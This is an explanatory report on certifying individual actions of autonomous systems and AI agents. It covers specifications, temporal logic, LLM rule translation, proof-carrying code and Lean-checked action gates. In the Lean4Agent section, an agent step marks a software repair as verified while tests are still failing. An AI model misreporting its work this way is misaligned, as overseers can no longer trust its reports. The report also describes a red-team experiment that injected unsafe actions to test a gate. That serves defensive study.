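# Certifying That an Autonomous System's Actions Are Correct

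## What it means to certify an action

An autonomous system makes decisions and acts on them without a person supervising each one. Examples include driverless taxis, some aircraft and a growing number of software agents. A software agent is usually a language model that calls tools, such as a mail program or a bank's payment interface. An action is a step that has an effect outside the system, such as a payment, a file deletion or a lane change. Because no person approves each action, anyone who wants to know whether one was correct needs another basis for judging it. Certifying an action means providing that basis, as evidence that someone else can check.

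*Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues, 2020) traces the certification of workers and machines back to the craft guilds of the twelfth century. A person using a hammer knows what it is for, follows the rules about its use, and can decide to break them in an emergency. Later machines took over much of the operation. A driverless car also takes over following the traffic rules but leaves people to decide when to break them, and a fully autonomous system would make that decision too. The paper considers how anyone could certify that such software is reliable. The question of how to certify its individual actions follows from that one.

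### An assistant with three rules

A small case helps to fix ideas. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, follows an assistant that sends email and transfers money on a user's behalf under three rules:

- It never emails personal data to a recipient who is not on an approved list.
- Its transfers to any one recipient never exceed a fixed cap per day.
- After the user revokes its access, it sends nothing further.

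The rules look similar, but they require different checks. Checking the cap requires a running total and a clock that the assistant cannot tamper with, while checking revocation requires remembering one fact. Ray counts both as rules that a program can test exactly. Whether an email contains personal data depends on its meaning. For example, "the flat above the bakery where Anna lives" gives away an address without a street or a number. For this rule, Ray assumes only a judge, which is a classifier that is sometimes wrong.

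Together the three rules form a specification, a description of what counts as correct. A specification written as rules on what a system may and may not do is also called a policy. Verification means checking that behavior meets the specification, and validation means checking that the specification describes what people want. Systems engineers summarize verification as "The system was built right" (SEBoK's *Verification (glossary)*) and validation as "The right system was built" (SEBoK's *Validation (glossary)*).

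If the assistant pays the same plumber's bill twice and both payments fit under the cap, it still passes verification, because no rule covers duplicates. An assistant that never sends anything would also pass. Fisher and colleagues have the same worry about an automated air traffic controller, which could prevent conflicts by grounding every aircraft. They ask regulators to state how much traffic the system must handle. Validation is also difficult because several groups want things from the same system. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (Charisi, Dennis and colleagues, 2017) names the system's designers, its users and regulators, each of whom needs their own reassurance.

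Auditors use some of these words differently. In ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international vocabulary standard for their field, verification can apply to claims about past events, and validation to claims about an intended future use. From here on, this report uses both words in the engineering sense. The standard's definition of an audit doesn't raise the same conflict. An auditor gathers relevant information about something and evaluates it objectively to determine how far it fulfills requirements fixed beforehand.

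Certification, in the traditional sense, involves an independent body. ISO's *Conformity assessment* describes it as written assurance from such a body that a product, process, service or system meets specific requirements. Fisher and colleagues define it as an independent body's determination of whether a system complies with the regulations, which they regard as more a legal assessment than a scientific one. The ISO/IEC definitions of independence are strict enough that a consultant who works on behalf of the maker and under its control still counts as the maker.

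Much of the recent writing on AI agents uses "certificate" more loosely, to mean data that software attaches to a single action, often with no outside body involved. By the traditional standard, that is closer to a maker's own declaration. The looser usage is defensible when the evidence comes with the certificate, because the recipient can then repeat the check and has less need to trust the issuer.

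### A permit and a U-turn

An action certificate is checkable evidence that one action met a stated specification, while a system certificate is approval of a whole system, or its maker, as meeting a standard. Driverless cars in California show how much the two can differ.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) approves the system. Under the rules announced in its *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), the maker of a light-duty vehicle must complete 50,000 test miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one before applying for commercial deployment. The maker must also first prepare a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use. A permit also limits where the vehicles may operate. CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for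 Waymo robotaxis* maps the area open to Waymo's robotaxis before and after the DMV enlarged it on November 21, 2025.

Two months before that expansion, police in San Bruno saw a driverless Waymo make an illegal U-turn. They stopped the car but, Newsday reported, found no driver to ticket. The company had approval to operate there, but the turn was still illegal. California has since created a separate procedure for individual maneuvers. Under the California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026), in effect since July 1, 2026, an officer who sees an alleged violation can issue a notice to the manufacturer. The manufacturer must send it to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer saw a danger to others and marked the notice for priority review.

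More serious cases followed on November 5, 2026, when three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on US Route 101, and the next day, when another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280. Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, gives these dates along with the company's claim of 95 percent fewer serious crashes than human drivers. The incidents are consistent with that claim, because the crash figure is an average over many miles and can include particular maneuvers that go badly wrong. The DMV nonetheless took the repeated incidents as evidence about the system, and on November 11 it barred the company's driverless service from the state's freeways. Paoletto (2026) reported the decision six days later in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*.

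A correct action also does not justify certifying the whole system. A Waymo car on a California freeway today might change lanes flawlessly, and the company would still have no permission to run a driverless service there. A system certificate would guarantee each action only if it rested on a proof covering everything the system could ever do, which test miles and a safety case do not provide.

The distinction between certifying a system and certifying an action also applies to software agents. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) proposes that a third-party body certify the agent as a system. The body would test the agent, examine the developer's evidence that it stays at or below a stated level of autonomy, and require renewal whenever the agent or its environment changes. Such a certificate would not show whether a particular payment was correct. Wang (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Agent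 Actions*, finds that the documents developers already produce do not include a single record of which action went ahead, on whose authority and with what approval. System cards describe the risks of a family of models, and tool traces show what ran. Even a system with a low error rate can send a user's money to the wrong account, and *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) argues for evidence about each action because a single one can be irreversible.

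### The parts of a certificate

A certificate needs the same six parts whether it covers a fleet or one payment. Suppose the assistant's second rule caps payments to each recipient at $500 a day. The assistant has sent a plumber $250 this morning and now proposes to send $200 more.

| Part | What it is | For the $200 payment |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The statement that the certificate supports | This transfer keeps today's total to this recipient at or below $500 |
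| Subject | The thing the claim is about | One transfer, with its amount, destination account and transaction number |
| Evidence | The material that supports the claim | Today's ledger for that account, showing $250, and the date from a trusted clock |
| Checker | The person or program that tests the evidence against the claim | A short program that adds 250 and 200 and compares the sum with 500 |
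| Issuer | The party that vouches for the result | The payment service, which signs it |
| Period of validity | The time or conditions within which the claim holds | Until midnight, or until another transfer to the plumber goes through |

The last row is easy to overlook. Suppose the assistant proposes two $200 payments to the plumber at the same time. Each check reads a total of $250 from the ledger, calculates a new total of $450, and passes. Together the payments bring the day's total to $650, which breaks the rule even though each certificate was accurate when the payment service issued it.

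*Sovereign Assurance Boundary* (2026), a design for agents that manage computing infrastructure, addresses this kind of failure. It ties each approval to a cryptographic digest, a short fingerprint, of the system state at the time of approval. The agent holds no standing credentials. A separate broker carries out the action after a check confirms that the evidence is fresh, the policy is still active and the approval has not been revoked. In the plumber example, the broker would also have to handle the payments one at a time and reject the second because the ledger no longer matched the fingerprint tied to its approval.

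Gabbay (2026), in *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI*, proposes a format in which the evidence is a mathematical proof. The certificate contains an identifier for the policy, the proposed action, the public data needed to check it, the approved key and parameters for the checking program, and the proof itself. What the proof establishes has the form

∃w : R(pub, w) = 0

The statement to be proved is that some private data w exists which, together with the public data, satisfies the rule as compiled for this action. If the private data were the ledger, a bank could confirm that the payment respects the cap without seeing the user's other transfers. The public data would then have to identify the correct ledger, perhaps by its fingerprint, because otherwise the prover could satisfy the compiled rule with an invented ledger.

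Gabbay's format deliberately has no field for an issuer, because the recipient need not trust the agent or repeat its computation. It also has no field for an expiry date, so the recipient would have to supply one. The proof covers only the encoded claim. As Gabbay points out, it does not show that the policy was wise or that the compiler that translated it is free of bugs.

### Before, during and after the action

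What a checker can know depends on when it checks. Before the system acts, the checker has to reason about possible consequences. At the moment of acting, it can examine the exact action proposed but has little time to do so. Afterwards, it can examine the results, but it is too late to prevent them.

There are hard limits on what can be certified about a whole system in advance. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) constructs a system that simulates an arbitrary computer program, takes one action for as long as the program runs, and switches to another for good if the program ever halts. Predicting the switch means predicting whether the program halts, which no procedure can do for all programs. So no procedure can both finish on every such system and always give the right verdict. This theorem does not apply to procedures that may abstain, to narrower classes of system, or to controllers that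 step in and change what the system does. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) covers methods that may abstain or run forever without an answer, provided that every agent they certify is safe. Even then, for each method there is an agent that makes the same request in every context, is safe on every input, and never receives the certificate. Neither result prevents the check on the plumber's payment, which is one addition and one comparison, and this is a good reason to certify actions even where nobody can certify the agent.

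Before a single action, a system is usually most uncertain about the state of the world. For example, a user may write "pay Sam" when there are two Sams. In *SafeCommit* (2026), the controller keeps a set of possible situations, calibrated to include the true one with probability at least 1 − α. It certifies an action only if the action is safe in every situation in the set. It can therefore certify an unsafe action only when the set omits the true situation, which happens with probability at most α. If the step that proposes candidate situations misses the true one with probability β, the bound rises to α + β. For example, if α is 5 percent and β is 2 percent, the probability of certifying an unsafe action is at most 7 percent.

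Some facts that bear on whether an action is correct are not settled until the system acts. If a user revokes access at noon, a proof completed that morning cannot take the decision into account. Checking such facts requires a runtime gate, a component in the action's path that allows, blocks or replaces a proposed action before it takes effect. Wang distinguishes integrations where the governing software can pause an action from "observe-only" ones, where it receives evidence only after execution and so cannot stop the action. Facts can also change while an action is under way. A lane change takes several seconds, during which another car may move into the gap.

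After the action is over, a checker has time to read the audit records and see what actually happened to the money. The weakness is that this evidence covers only the past. Fisher and colleagues consider an assessor who has logs of real runs, a precise model derived from them and a tool that checks the model against every requirement. Even this assessor could certify only the runs in the logs, not other possible runs that have yet to be observed.

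### Rules, exceptions and reasons

The assistant's three rules are all absolute, which keeps things simple but is not very realistic. Fisher and colleagues sort an autonomous system's decisions into three layers. The reactions layer handles low-level control in constant feedback with the surroundings, as an autopilot does. The rules layer contains explicit rules for normal operation, such as the rules of the air. The principles layer is for situations that no rule covers, or in which obeying the rule would do harm. Their aviation example of this layer is airmanship.

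Correctness means something different in each layer. Holding an altitude is correct within a tolerance, and stopping at a red light is correct because a rule requires it. Driving briefly on the wrong side of the road to get around an obstacle breaks a rule but may still be the right decision. Another case is a failing drone that can either cross a virtual boundary around an unpopulated area or crash where people live. It should cross the boundary and clearly warn air traffic control, but a checker that has only the rules would mark the crossing as a violation. A gate that enforces the assistant's cap would likewise block a $600 transfer to a relative stranded abroad, and the block would be correct under the specification.

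Fisher and colleagues hold that an assessor sometimes needs to know both what a system did and why. They compare two cars that break the speed limit. One has the wrong limit stored, and the other has calculated that speeding briefly is the best way to avoid an accident. A roadside camera would record the same thing in both cases, but the first car needs its data corrected, while the second raises the question of whether speeding was justified. How much the reason matters depends on the specification. German law at the time did not allow speeding even in life-threatening situations, so both cars would have violated it, and the reason would have mattered only for the repair.

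They favor building the decision-making part as a "rational agent", a program with explicit goals, beliefs and intentions, so that an assessor can check its reasons. A language model contains no such explicit list. If the email assistant pays the wrong person, the assessor has to rely on what the model read and wrote before it paid, which is weaker evidence of why it acted.

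## Stating what counts as a correct action

A checker needs a statement of what makes an action correct that is precise enough to test. For a single action, this usually means a precondition, which must be true before the action starts, and a postcondition, which must be true when it finishes. An invariant must stay true throughout. A temporal rule governs the order of events in a trace, which is the sequence of actions in one run.

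The email assistant's $500 cap can take the first three of these forms. Let T(r) be the total sent to recipient r so far today, in dollars, and let a be the amount of the proposed transfer. A prime marks a value after the transfer.

- Precondition: T(r) + a ≤ 500
- Postcondition: T′(r) = T(r) + a, and T′(q) = T(q) for every other recipient q
- Invariant: T(r) ≤ 500 for every recipient r

If payments go through one at a time, the postcondition makes the new total T(r) + a. The precondition limits that sum to 500, so the invariant holds after every transfer. If the payment service sent the plumber $200 but recorded $20, the postcondition would fail, and later checks would start from a total that was too low.

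Rules about the order of events require temporal logic. In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) found that 13 of the 38 studies they reviewed used it, more than used any other formalism. Its usual version, linear temporal logic, adds a few operators to ordinary logic. G p means that p holds now and at every later step. F p means that p holds now or at some later step, X p means that p holds at the next step, and p U q means that p holds until q does. The signs ¬, ∧, ∨ and → stand for "not", "and", "or" and "if … then".

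| Rule | Formula | What the checker must establish |
|---|---|---|
| Personal data goes only to approved recipients | G((send(m, r) ∧ personal(m)) → approved(r)) | Who the recipient is, whether the list includes them, and whether the message contains personal data |
| No recipient gets more than $500 a day | G(T(r) ≤ 500) | The running total and the date |
| Nothing goes out after revocation | G(revoke → G ¬act) | Whether the user has revoked access |

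Here send(m, r) means that the assistant emails message m to recipient r, revoke marks the step when the user withdraws access, and act marks any step when the assistant sends an email or makes a transfer. The formulas apply to every message and recipient.

Writing the rules this way requires choices that the English left open. "Sends nothing further" might cover only email, whereas act also covers transfers. The revocation formula also forbids the assistant from ever acting again, even if the user restores access the next day. Replacing its second half with ¬act U restore would lift the ban once access is restored, but the standard definition of U requires the second event to happen eventually. The formula would therefore be false for a user who never restored access, even if the assistant had done nothing wrong. Logicians use a "weak until", which drops that requirement.

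A fourth rule could rule out an assistant that obeys by doing nothing. It would require every permitted transfer the user requests to go out eventually, written as G(request → F paid). No finite trace can show a breach of that rule, because the payment might still go out later. Adding a deadline, such as one hour, makes the rule a safety property, meaning that every violation shows at a definite point in the trace.

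### Terms that a program can test

The formula for personal data is as precise as the one for the cap. Comparing T(r) with 500 settles every case for the cap, but no similar comparison settles whether personal(m) is true. A program could search each message for phone numbers and street addresses. That test would be exact, but it would check a narrower rule, and a message containing "the flat above the bakery" would pass. According to Charisi and colleagues, this limit is general, and a program can implement an abstract guideline only in a reduced form tied to one interpretation.

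One option is to keep the intended term and rely on a judge, accepting its errors. Another is to use a stricter rule that can be checked exactly. Forbidding all email to recipients outside the approved list guarantees compliance with the personal-data rule and needs only a lookup, but it also stops the assistant from emailing a new restaurant to book a table. A compromise is to call the judge only for unlisted recipients, since the formula is true for listed ones whatever the message contains.

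### How well language models translate rules

Few users can write temporal logic, so developers have turned to language models to translate plain-language requirements into it. Dantas and colleagues call specification the bottleneck in making agents safe. Their main evidence is that the formal version matched the meaning of the description in only 24.8 to 34.2 percent of translations on one benchmark.

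*Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, July 2024) tested models on writing PDDL, a language for describing tasks to planning programs. PDDL treats a state as a set of true facts, and defines an action by its preconditions, the facts it makes true and the facts it makes false. The models received these action definitions and had to write the starting state and the goal for tasks such as stacking blocks. A program then turned each answer and its reference solution into graphs, added any facts that the goal implied, and checked whether the objects could be paired so that the graphs were identical.

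GPT-4o, with no examples or extra training, wrote files that a parser could read in 96.1 percent of cases and that a planner could solve in 94.4 percent, but only 24.8 percent were correct. The 34.2 percent figure is for Gemma 2 27B, an open-weight model, after fine-tuning. Many of the errors were formal slips. Models repeatedly declared types for objects in puzzles that had no types, probably because other published versions of the same puzzles include them.

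Newer models do far better than the 2024 models behind the range that Dantas and colleagues cite. In *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026) tested models on about 60 Planetarium problems. On the first attempt, GPT-5.5 got 55 of 59 right and Opus 4.7 got 58 of 60. GPT-4.1-mini got 11 of 60, a lower rate than GPT-4o's in the original study, so the improvement probably isn't due to an easier sample.

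The remaining errors are hard to catch. After a round of repairs, all 59 of GPT-5.5's files passed a parser, a planner, a plan validator and a language-model critic, including four that still differed in meaning from the reference. In a separate audit of 24 outputs, a weaker critic based on GPT-4.1-mini matched human reviewers' judgments in 13 cases, barely better than chance. Results on problems involving time and quantities are harder to interpret because, as Rosa and colleagues point out, a file can differ from the reference and still be a valid description of the task. GPT-5.5 reproduced the reference file for at most 13 percent of these problems, and Opus 4.7 for at most 25 percent.

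Benchmark descriptions also tend to spell out every fact, which real requirements rarely do. Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Models as Higher-Order Planning Formalizers* that Gemini 3 Flash maintained 100 percent accuracy with up to 100 blocks when the text described them line by line. Accuracy often fell when a short sentence stood for a very large specification, as in "all even-numbered ones are in one stack". The strongest models largely overcame this problem when asked to write a short program that generates the specification.

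Translation into temporal logic remains less reliable. In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, Newcomb and Ochoa (2026) gave six models 15 requirements from real software documents, five times each. Success on a single attempt ranged from 63 percent for GPT 5-mini to 83 percent for GPT 5.2. The models did well on a requirement with many conditions, but averaged 17 percent on a short one that permitted a manual override except in two situations. A typical wrong answer, simplified, was G(¬e → X p), where e means that an exception applies and p means that the system permits the override. This formula doesn't restrict the system when e is true, so it still holds if the system permits the override then. A correct translation also needs G(e → ¬p). The models scored only 27 percent on a rule that let only the person who started a call talk while others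 listened. Policies for agents consist largely of permissions and exceptions like these, so the average scores probably overstate how well the models would translate them.

Bayat, Ozay and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation*, built a harder test from 1,475 computer-generated formulas. Without examples, Opus 4.7 translated 68 percent correctly and GPT-5.5 63 percent, and accuracy fell as the formulas grew more complex. Some formulas nest temporal operators nine deep, far deeper than any of the assistant's rules. Some errors came from the machine-written English paraphrases. Human reviewers rewrote 29 percent of the paraphrases, which raised average scores by about nine points. They reviewed only paraphrases that every model had failed, so their corrections could only raise scores.

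A test closer to office work used an 88-rule policy for an agent that handles medical records. Earlier researchers had coded 23 of the rules by hand. In *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026) had a language model translate the policy into Cedar, a language for access rules. An exact checker rejected syntax errors, contradictions and vacuous rules, while a judge compared the meaning with the original. With the earlier hand-coded safeguards in place, the new rules blocked 85 of the 86 runs on ordinary tasks in which the agent tried to write to a record. Mondl and colleagues take this as a sign of broader coverage, but it could also mean that the rules were too strict. The evaluation did not measure whether the agent could still do its job. Cedar also does not store information between requests, so another program would have to supply the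 running total for a rule like the daily cap.

The evidence on specification as a whole is thin, as Dantas and colleagues acknowledge. Only eight of their 38 studies deal mainly with it. They give seven of their nine main claims the lowest rating on GRADE, a scale for rating the certainty of a body of evidence. When they repeated their search in September 2026, they found ten eligible studies that the first search had missed. Calling specification "the bottleneck" is a reasonable judgment, but nobody has measured it against the other difficulties.

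### A valid certificate for a wrong payment

Suppose the user writes "never send anyone more than $500 a day", and the translator drops the last two words:

G(pay(r, a) → a ≤ 500)

The assistant paid the plumber $250 this morning and now proposes to pay $400. The checker compares 400 with 500 and passes the payment, and the payment service signs the certificate. The plumber has now received $650, which the user wanted to prevent. The certificate is still valid, because the evidence is accurate and the checker has no bug. A mathematical proof in Gabbay's format would also succeed. A bank that repeated the check would repeat the translator's mistake and get the same answer.

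Omissions like this were the most common fault Newcomb and Ochoa recorded, with 32 cases among their 450 formulas. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) warns that a translator may also add a rule that the source text does not support, or misstate a condition. An added rule has the opposite effect from the missing words. If the translator had applied the $500 cap to all recipients together, the checker would refuse payments the user wanted.

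### When breaking the rule is right

Even an accurate translation can mark the right action as a violation. Fisher and colleagues' two speeding cars, one with the wrong limit stored and the other trying to avoid an accident, show what is at stake in the wording. Let v be the car's speed and L the legal limit. Under G(v ≤ L), both cars are in violation. A drafter who wants to excuse the second car could write

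G(v ≤ L ∨ necessary)

where necessary means that no lawful maneuver would avoid a collision. The car with the wrong limit still fails. The other car can now pass, but its certificate needs much more evidence than a speed reading, such as the positions of nearby vehicles and a calculation showing that braking would not have worked. It would be easier to check whether the car believed that speeding was necessary, at least in a system that stores its beliefs explicitly. But that version would also excuse a car that sped up because of a faulty sensor.

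Engineers can't settle which formula is right. Fisher and colleagues report a German position that allowed no such exception, on the grounds that a driver may not endanger one person even to save another.

Another approach is to rank the rules. Fisher and colleagues suggest asking which rules are hard constraints, which can be violated, and how bad each possible outcome would be. A drone bound to crash should then hit a pile of trash rather than the parked car beside it. Charisi and colleagues describe a program that has an ordered list of principles and chooses the available action that violates them least. Whether an action is correct then depends on the alternatives, so its certificate has to cover them too.

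### Validating a specification

A checker cannot detect mistakes in its own specification, so people have to look for them by other means, most directly through review by those who know the work. Charisi and colleagues expect regulators to set the overall requirements with help from domain experts, while designers and users add their own. Fisher and colleagues suggest starting from the licensing of people who now do the job, including what examiners take for granted. Examiners don't test whether a pilot knows that passengers need time to fasten their seat belts, or whether the pilot wants to avoid a crash, but someone has to write these things down for software.

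Experts and users may not be able to read the formulas, so Bayat and colleagues translate each one back into English by fixed grammatical rules and ask the user to confirm the result before the system acts on it. The faulty cap would become something like "always, if the assistant pays a recipient, the amount is at most 500". The fixed rules matter because a language model might restore the missing "a day" and hide the error. The user still has to notice the omission. Newcomb and Ochoa recommend adding a timeline diagram of each formula.

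Worked scenarios test a specification against cases whose answers people already know. For the cap, one scenario is a $250 payment followed by a $400 payment on the same day, which the rule should reject. The faulty formula accepts it, which exposes the error. Useful scenarios also include actions that the rules should allow, such as $250 followed by $200, and emergencies in which people would want an exception. This method misses situations that nobody thought of.

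Programs can help check the rules for consistency. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* proposes checking that every requirement in the source text has at least one formal rule, then searching the rules for contradictions, redundancies and surprising permissions. The first check would miss the faulty cap, because a rule for it exists.

A stronger test is to state a broader goal and try to prove that the rules together imply it. Suppose the user wants no recipient to get more than $3,500 in any seven calendar days. The correct cap guarantees this, because seven days at $500 per recipient add up to $3,500. Suppose the user also wants to spend no more than $2,000 a day in total. The assistant could obey every rule and still spend $2,500 by paying five recipients $500 each. This counterexample shows that the specification also needs a cap on the daily total. For larger sets of rules,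 a solver can search for such counterexamples automatically.

### What a partial specification can rule out

A more basic objection is that no specification can capture everything people want. Charisi and colleagues note that a machine has no common sense unless someone programs it in, and that nobody can anticipate every interpretation of an abstract guideline. Fisher and colleagues observe that specifications tend to leave out whatever a human operator would obviously never do. No list of such prohibitions can be complete, so an action can satisfy every written rule and still be something nobody wanted.

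A specification can be useful without being complete. A correct daily cap, for example, limits what an assistant can send to any one recipient, whatever else the user wants and however badly the assistant misunderstands it. Charisi and colleagues similarly argue that proofs covering only part of a system still provide some evidence, as long as the people relying on them know how much they cover.

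The reply is convincing for harms that someone has identified and can describe in terms a checker can test. It does not justify calling an action correct without naming the rules the action met. If the limit is $500 a day for each receiving account, a thief with ten accounts can trick the assistant into sending $5,000 a day, and every transfer would come with a valid certificate.

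## Proving an action correct before it runs

A written rule sets requirements for actions, but someone still has to show that a particular action meets them, preferably before the action has any effect. The most demanding way to do this is with a mathematical proof that a program can check.

### Proof-carrying code

Necula, in *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997), considered how a computer could safely run a program written by a stranger. A digital signature would show who wrote the program, but even trusted people make mistakes. Necula's alternative was to make the producer supply a proof that the program obeys a safety policy. Finding a proof can be slow and may need human help, but checking one is quick and mechanical. The method works in four steps:

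1. The recipient publishes the policy, which lists the permitted operations, the conditions for each, and the precondition that will hold when the program starts.
2. A fixed procedure turns the program's instructions into a logical formula, the verification condition. If the formula is true, the program cannot break the policy.
3. The producer proves the formula and sends the proof along with the program.
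4. The recipient computes the formula again from the program it received, checks the proof against it, and runs the program only if the proof is valid.

The fourth step prevents tampering from causing a policy violation. If someone alters the program, the formula usually changes and the old proof no longer proves it. If the check still succeeds, the altered program also obeys the policy.

Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, had already tried the method on packet filters, short programs that pick out the network messages an application needs. Their four filters had 8 to 47 instructions each. Checking a proof took 0.8 to 2.4 milliseconds, and the checker was about five pages of code. After that one check, the filters ran about ten times faster than filters in a standard system that tests each memory access as it happens. Finding a proof automatically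 took 5 to 10 seconds, but sometimes a programmer had to supply a missing fact about arithmetic.

Necula doubted that proving finished programs this way would scale to programs of realistic size, and thought it more promising to have compilers produce the proofs as they translate. Neither approach helps much with a language model, because its behavior comes from billions of learned numbers, not source code that someone could annotate and prove correct. Later agent designs therefore leave the model unproved and check the actions it proposes.

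### A transfer certificate in Lean

*Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* applies this idea using Lean, a language for writing mathematical statements and proofs. Lean's kernel, a small core program, checks every proof. Suppose the email assistant has a $500 daily cap, has sent the plumber $400, and tries to send $80 more.

1. The language model proposes the transfer, giving its type, recipient and amount. It has no power to make the payment itself.
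2. The formal layer checks the precondition, 400 + 80 ≤ 500. This is true, and the kernel can confirm it by calculation.
3. A typed executor, a program that accepts only actions in a declared format, makes the transfer.
4. The formal layer checks the postcondition, which is that the plumber's new total is 400 + 80 = 480 and nobody else's total has changed.
5. The system issues a certificate containing the action, the states before and after it, and proofs that both conditions held and that the executor leads from the first state to the second.

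If the assistant proposes $150 instead, the precondition becomes 550 ≤ 500, which has no proof. The certificate then has an empty field, so the kernel rejects it and the executor never runs.

A trajectory certificate links the certificates for successive actions, and each action must start from the state where the previous one ended. If an $80 payment raises the total from $400 to $480, the next certificate must start from $480. A second $80 payment would pass if checked against the old total, but it fails against the new one because it would bring the total to $560, which is over the limit.

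Only the precondition must be established before the money moves, and the complete certificate comes afterwards. Proving the result in advance requires a model of what the executor does. For a running total, the model is a single addition, so Lean can compute the total of 480 before the payment is sent. This calculation doesn't prove that the bank's ledger will also show 480.

In the paper's worked example, an agent tidying a user's notes may delete drafts that are more than 30 days old, belong to the user and lie inside a permitted folder. A 52-day-old file meets all the conditions, but a shared design document fails the precondition because it belongs to the team. The system still carries out the seven deletions that pass, blocks the other two and lists them for the user.

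The paper also reports a small experiment in a file system. Its author inserted 18 unsafe actions into runs of an agent based on GPT-5, because the model almost always refused when he tried to trick it into proposing them. The Lean-checked gate blocked 12 of the 18, while a list of forbidden patterns blocked 5. The gate blocked none of the six legitimate destructive actions, but it fell far short of the target, set in advance, of blocking 95 percent of the unsafe ones.

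Five of the six actions that got through were deletions in a task whose rules allowed up to five. The sixth moved a recently changed file, and the rule for moving files had no age limit. Every action that passed had satisfied the rules that applied to it, so the misses happened because the rules were too loose, not because the proofs failed. The block rate is very uncertain because there were only 18 attempts (the 95 percent interval is 44 to 89 percent).

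The paper describes these certificates as "axiom-free", meaning that the proofs rest on no unproved mathematical assumptions. A proof can be axiom-free even if a condition such as "owner = user" fails to capture what people want protected, or if the owner recorded for a file is wrong.

### When the recorded balance is out of date

The proof that 400 + 80 ≤ 500 shows that the payment stays within the $500 limit only if the recorded spending of $400 is accurate. If the user sent the plumber $60 by phone an hour ago and the assistant's record doesn't show it yet, the new payment would bring the actual total to $540.

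| | Recorded total | Actual total |
|---|---|---|
| Before the transfer | $400 | $460 |
| After sending $80 | $480 | $540 |
| Within the $500 cap? | Yes | No |

Lean accepts the certificate, but the payment breaks the cap. The proof is correct, but it applies to a state in which the plumber has received $400, and the actual state was different. Necula and Lee's safety theorem likewise holds only if the program starts in a state that satisfies the precondition. In their case, the operating system could ensure this because it started the program itself. A payment service can ensure this only if every transfer goes through the service.

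Whether the postcondition reveals the error depends on where the executor gets the new total. If the executor adds 80 to its own record, it gets 480 and the postcondition holds. If it reads the bank's ledger again, it finds 540, which is not 400 + 80. The check then fails and no certificate can cover the transfer, but the plumber already has the money.

One remedy, as with the two simultaneous $200 payments, is to handle transfers one at a time and check each against the current ledger. Where that isn't possible, the rule can include a margin. If payments by other routes can add at most $60 before the record catches up, the precondition

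T(r) + a + 60 ≤ 500

keeps the true total within the cap. With a recorded total of $400, it allows at most $40 more and so blocks the $80 transfer. It would also block that transfer on a day when the user had sent nothing by phone. And the $60 limit is a new assumption, which holds only if something enforces it.

### Proofs about an agent's workflow

Some mistakes begin well before the final action, in how an agent's steps fit together. For example, an assistant might read an invoice, check the amount against an order and then pay. If the checking step never receives the order, it cannot compare the amounts, even if the payment step carefully checks that the payment is within the cap.

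*Lean4Agent* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used Lean to look for such faults in workflows, the written step-by-step plans that an agent follows. The system's first layer checks structure, for example whether a step reads a variable that no earlier step has produced. The second gives each step a precondition and a postcondition, and proves that the earlier steps supply what each later one needs. It can also detect when a step depends on a conversation that the step has no access to. The third layer examines a finished run to find the step that failed, using Lean where it can and a language-model judge where a condition is written only in ordinary English.

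The second-layer proof by Wang and colleagues makes a large assumption, that if a step's precondition holds, the language model can carry out the step so that its postcondition holds. For the invoice, Lean could prove that the payment step will receive a correctly formatted amount from a step meant to check it, but the proof assumes that the model read the amount correctly and did not, for example, mistake $80 for $800.

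The researchers also tested whether passing the proof made a practical difference. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write 40 workflows and their formal conditions. For each of two benchmarks, they then picked three workflows that passed the second layer and three that failed, and ran them with five other models.

| Task | Workflows that passed | Workflows that failed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 hard software repairs | 58.3% solved | 43.5% solved | 14.8 points |
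| 100 questions about AI papers | 36.6% correct | 27.5% correct | 9.1 points |

The differences are substantial, and all five models did better with the passing workflows on both tasks. But each group had only three workflows, and the passing ones may also have been better written in ways unrelated to the proof. Wang and colleagues report that smaller models generally gained more. That is true of the software repairs, but on the questions about papers, the larger models gained more on average.

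A manual review of 1,460 formal conditions found 36 errors, nearly all of which made a condition too permissive. Correcting the errors changed none of the verdicts.

Even with workflows that passed, the models failed about 42 percent of the repairs. In one failed run, the third layer traced the problem to a step that had marked a repair as verified while tests were still failing. A proof about the workflow could not prevent this, because the step didn't do what the plan assumed.

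### Bounding what a learned controller can do

A neural network trained on data may control an autonomous vehicle's steering or braking. The network contains no written rules to inspect, but its arithmetic is fixed once training ends. A verifier can therefore calculate limits on its output for a whole set of inputs at once. Testing cannot do this because it covers only the inputs that someone tried.

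Take a toy controller whose input x is a car's distance from the center of its lane, between −1 and 1 meter. Its output, the steering effort, is

u = max(0, x) + max(0, −x)

The rule is that u, the sum of two terms, must never exceed 1.5. The simplest method bounds each term separately. Each can be as large as 1, so the bound on u is 2, which is too loose to prove the rule. The rule still holds, because the two terms are never large at the same time.

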